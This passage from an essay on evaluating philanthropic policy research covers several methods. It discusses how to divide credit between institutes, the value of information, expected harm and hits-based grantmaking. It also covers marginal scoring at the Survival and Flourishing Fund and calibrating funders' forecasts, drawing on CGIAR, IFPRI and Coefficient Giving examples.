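Evaluators who don't measure time saved usually interview the people involved and choose a percentage to represent the research's share of the credit. The Science Council's report calls such percentages "somewhat arbitrary". Bruce Gardner, the economist who guided its case studies, found the evidence of influence more convincing than he had expected, but wrote that "quantifying the share of credit appears impossible". The council liked the idea of measuring time saved but thought a precise number of months or years was hard to defend.

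An evaluator can make percentages of credit add up to 100%, which is often not true of claims about what would have happened without each organisation. Suppose a reform worth $5 million to the public happens only if two institutes both work on it, and each spends $3 million. Each can truthfully say that the public would have lost $5 million without its work. Both grants look worthwhile when judged separately, but together the donors have spent $6 million to gain $5 million.

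Donors can also make the opposite mistake and credit neither institute. If either could have brought about the reform alone, neither made a difference given that the other was there. A donor who assessed each separately might stop funding both and lose the reform. Donors need to work out the value of the whole effort first, and then what each grant adds to it. This matters for AI research because the same few funders support many of the institutes, and a funder, its adviser and the institute may all report the same success.

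A valuation also needs to include a share of the cost of the earlier research that a project relied on. In one of the council's cases, the International Rice Research Institute showed that pesticides did more harm to Filipino farmers' health than good to the rice crop, and the government restricted the most toxic ones. The council noted that farmers could manage without them partly because of earlier research on pest-resistant rice and other ways to control pests. Leaving out the cost of that earlier work makes the health research look cheaper than it was. Similarly, a paper on taxing AI profits may depend on years of data collection that somebody else paid for.

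### Research that changes nothing or does harm

The formula gives no value to research that confirms a good plan, although such research can be well worth funding. Suppose a ministry is about to spend $1 billion on a retraining programme that has a 60% chance of producing $1.5 billion in benefits and a 40% chance of producing only $500 million. Going ahead would gain $100 million on average. If a trial showed the outcome in advance, the ministry could cancel a bad programme, and its average gain would rise to $300 million.

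The trial is therefore worth up to $200 million, even though it has a 60% chance of confirming the plan. If the ministry would ignore a bad result half the time, the trial is worth $100 million. Economists call this approach the value of information, and using it requires estimating what officials believe and how far the evidence would move them. None of the council's seven case studies included an attempt to measure this, and Renkow concludes that nobody has yet found a practical way to do it.

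IFPRI's research in Mexico helped to keep a policy in place. IFPRI evaluated PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families on conditions such as sending their children to school. Such programmes usually ended when Mexico's government changed, but PROGRESA survived in much the same form. The Science Council credits IFPRI's reputation and the quality of the programme with helping it last.

Research can also have a negative value. Ryan warns that rushing out results could lead to wrong decisions that cost more than timely advice is worth. Renkow gives the example of research promoted by farmers' organisations that leads to higher tariffs and more expensive food for poor consumers. A formula based on the assumption that such a policy is good would count the harm as a benefit.

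To allow for this, the funder can subtract the expected harm. Suppose the research in the first example also has a 0.5% chance of causing a bad scheme that costs the public $5 billion a year and lasts four years. The institute's 10% share of the expected harm is

0.005 × 4 × $5 billion × 0.10 = $10 million

The expected harm from the bad scheme cancels the whole expected benefit of the good one, even though the good scheme is four times as likely. Only one year of the good scheme's benefit counts, because it would have come a year later without the research. The bad scheme wouldn't have existed without the research, so all four years of its harm count. Funders should therefore care a lot about whether a policy is easy to reverse, and may want to pay for a second team to check the work before anyone promotes it.

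### How funders choose without the formula

Renkow found few full valuations of CGIAR's policy research after about 2010. He thinks this is because a research centre spends more time and money on them than it gains. At a 2014 workshop, some donors said numbers would be nice, but they mostly needed convincing accounts for colleagues who weren't economists. According to IFPRI's *Workshop on best practice methods for assessing the impact of policy-oriented research*, weak methods make it hard to decide which policy research to fund. But it isn't clear that better numbers would have changed many decisions. Raitzer and Kelley (2008), in *Assessing the Contribution of Impact Assessment to Donor Decisions*, noted that there had been little formal analysis of how much such studies influence donors.

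The formula is hard to apply to Forethought. Its head wrote in a 2025 appeal for donations that "it's pretty unclear how to BOTEC our work", meaning how to estimate its value with a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He called the institute a good bet but a high-variance one, because the value of its research would come mostly from a few big successes.

A break-even calculation for Forethought is easy to do but not very useful. If preventing a permanent dictatorship is worth $10 trillion, Forethought's smaller budget for 2026, $4.1 million, would need to reduce the chance of one by one in 2.4 million to be justified. Nobody could measure such a small change, as with the extinction risk in Jones's model of total spending. Any other institute with the same budget and aim would pass the same test, so a donor couldn't use it to choose between them.

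Coefficient Giving tries to compare grants at the margin. It aims for an extra dollar to do about as much good in any of its funds, so if one fund offers more, money should move there until the returns are equal. Grants can be ranked this way without a full valuation, because an error that doubles every estimate doesn't change their order. The ranking still requires some common measure of good, which a grantmaker comparing a paper on AI coups with a malaria vaccine has to construct mostly by judgement.

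Comparison at the margin also misses grants that aren't available yet, such as those for organisations that Coefficient has to help found. Some of Coefficient's best results came from small, early grants. In the 2010s, a few small grants to campaigners made it the largest funder of a new movement for building more homes, and those campaigners have since helped to win major reforms in New York and California. Alexander Berger admits that such grants didn't always look promising at the time. Coefficient named this approach "hits-based giving" when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

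If each $1 million grant has a 10% chance of producing something worth $50 million and otherwise produces nothing, the average return is five times the money spent, but there is a 35% chance that ten such grants will all fail. A good funder with bad luck could therefore look the same as a bad one for years. A list of large successes like the one Coefficient has published is not enough to tell them apart, because readers also need to know how many grants failed and what they cost. One success can matter a great deal. By Ryan's figures, the Vietnam project alone produced benefits equal to between 42% and 84% of everything donors had given IFPRI in its first twenty years.

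The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators, called recommenders, to state how the value of each additional dollar falls as a grant grows. The table shows hypothetical scores from one evaluator for two institutes.

| Next $100,000 | Value at institute A | Value at institute B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 4 |

If this evaluator has $500,000 to allocate, a computer gives each $100,000 to the institute with the highest remaining score. Institute A gets $200,000 and institute B gets $300,000, for a total value of 34. Ranking the institutes and giving the favourite its full $400,000 first would produce a total of only 27. The scores therefore include an estimate of each institute's room for more funding, which a single grade would leave out.

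The fund's donors decide how much weight to give each evaluator. The process tends to favour a project that one evaluator loves over one that everybody mildly likes, which suits a search for rare successes. It also lets one badly mistaken enthusiast get a project funded. The scores only compare applications with one another, so they won't show that every application in a round is weak unless evaluators also compare the applications with keeping the money for later.

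### Scoring the forecasts

All these methods depend on judgement, and a funder can test its judgement by writing down forecasts when it makes a grant and scoring them later. Coefficient did something like this informally in 2015, when it hired Lewis Bollard to lead its work on farm animals and publicly worried that he might lack experience. It now credits his team with improving the lives of billions of animals. A numerical forecast would have been more useful because Coefficient could have scored it.

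A funder would learn very little from forecasting only the final result. If 50 grants each have a 2% chance of changing a policy, there is a 36% chance that none will, even if the forecasts are exactly right. Dividing the 2% into steps is better. For instance, it might be the product of a 40% chance that an official asks for more detail on a proposal, a 25% chance that the proposal then appears in a draft bill, and a 20% chance that the bill then passes a year sooner than it otherwise would have.

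After 50 such grants, the funder should expect about 20 requests from officials for more detail and five draft bills. If only ten officials ask, the chance of the first step looks closer to 20% than 40%, and the overall chance falls to 1%. The expected benefit in the first example would then drop from $10 million to $5 million. The funder could learn this within two or three years.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy published results for its staff's predictions about their grants. The predictions were fairly well calibrated overall, meaning that things staff thought 70% likely happened roughly 70% of the time. But the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and many predictions were about whether a grantee would reach its own milestones. A funder of policy research would learn more if someone else scored the predictions and if they covered what officials did.

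Scoring has limits, because a correct forecast that a bill would pass doesn't show that the research helped to pass it. A funder could get some evidence of whether it helped by also following up applications it nearly funded, which the Think Tank Initiative's funders never did. Grantees may also propose easy questions if their next grant depends on the score, so the funder should choose the questions itself.
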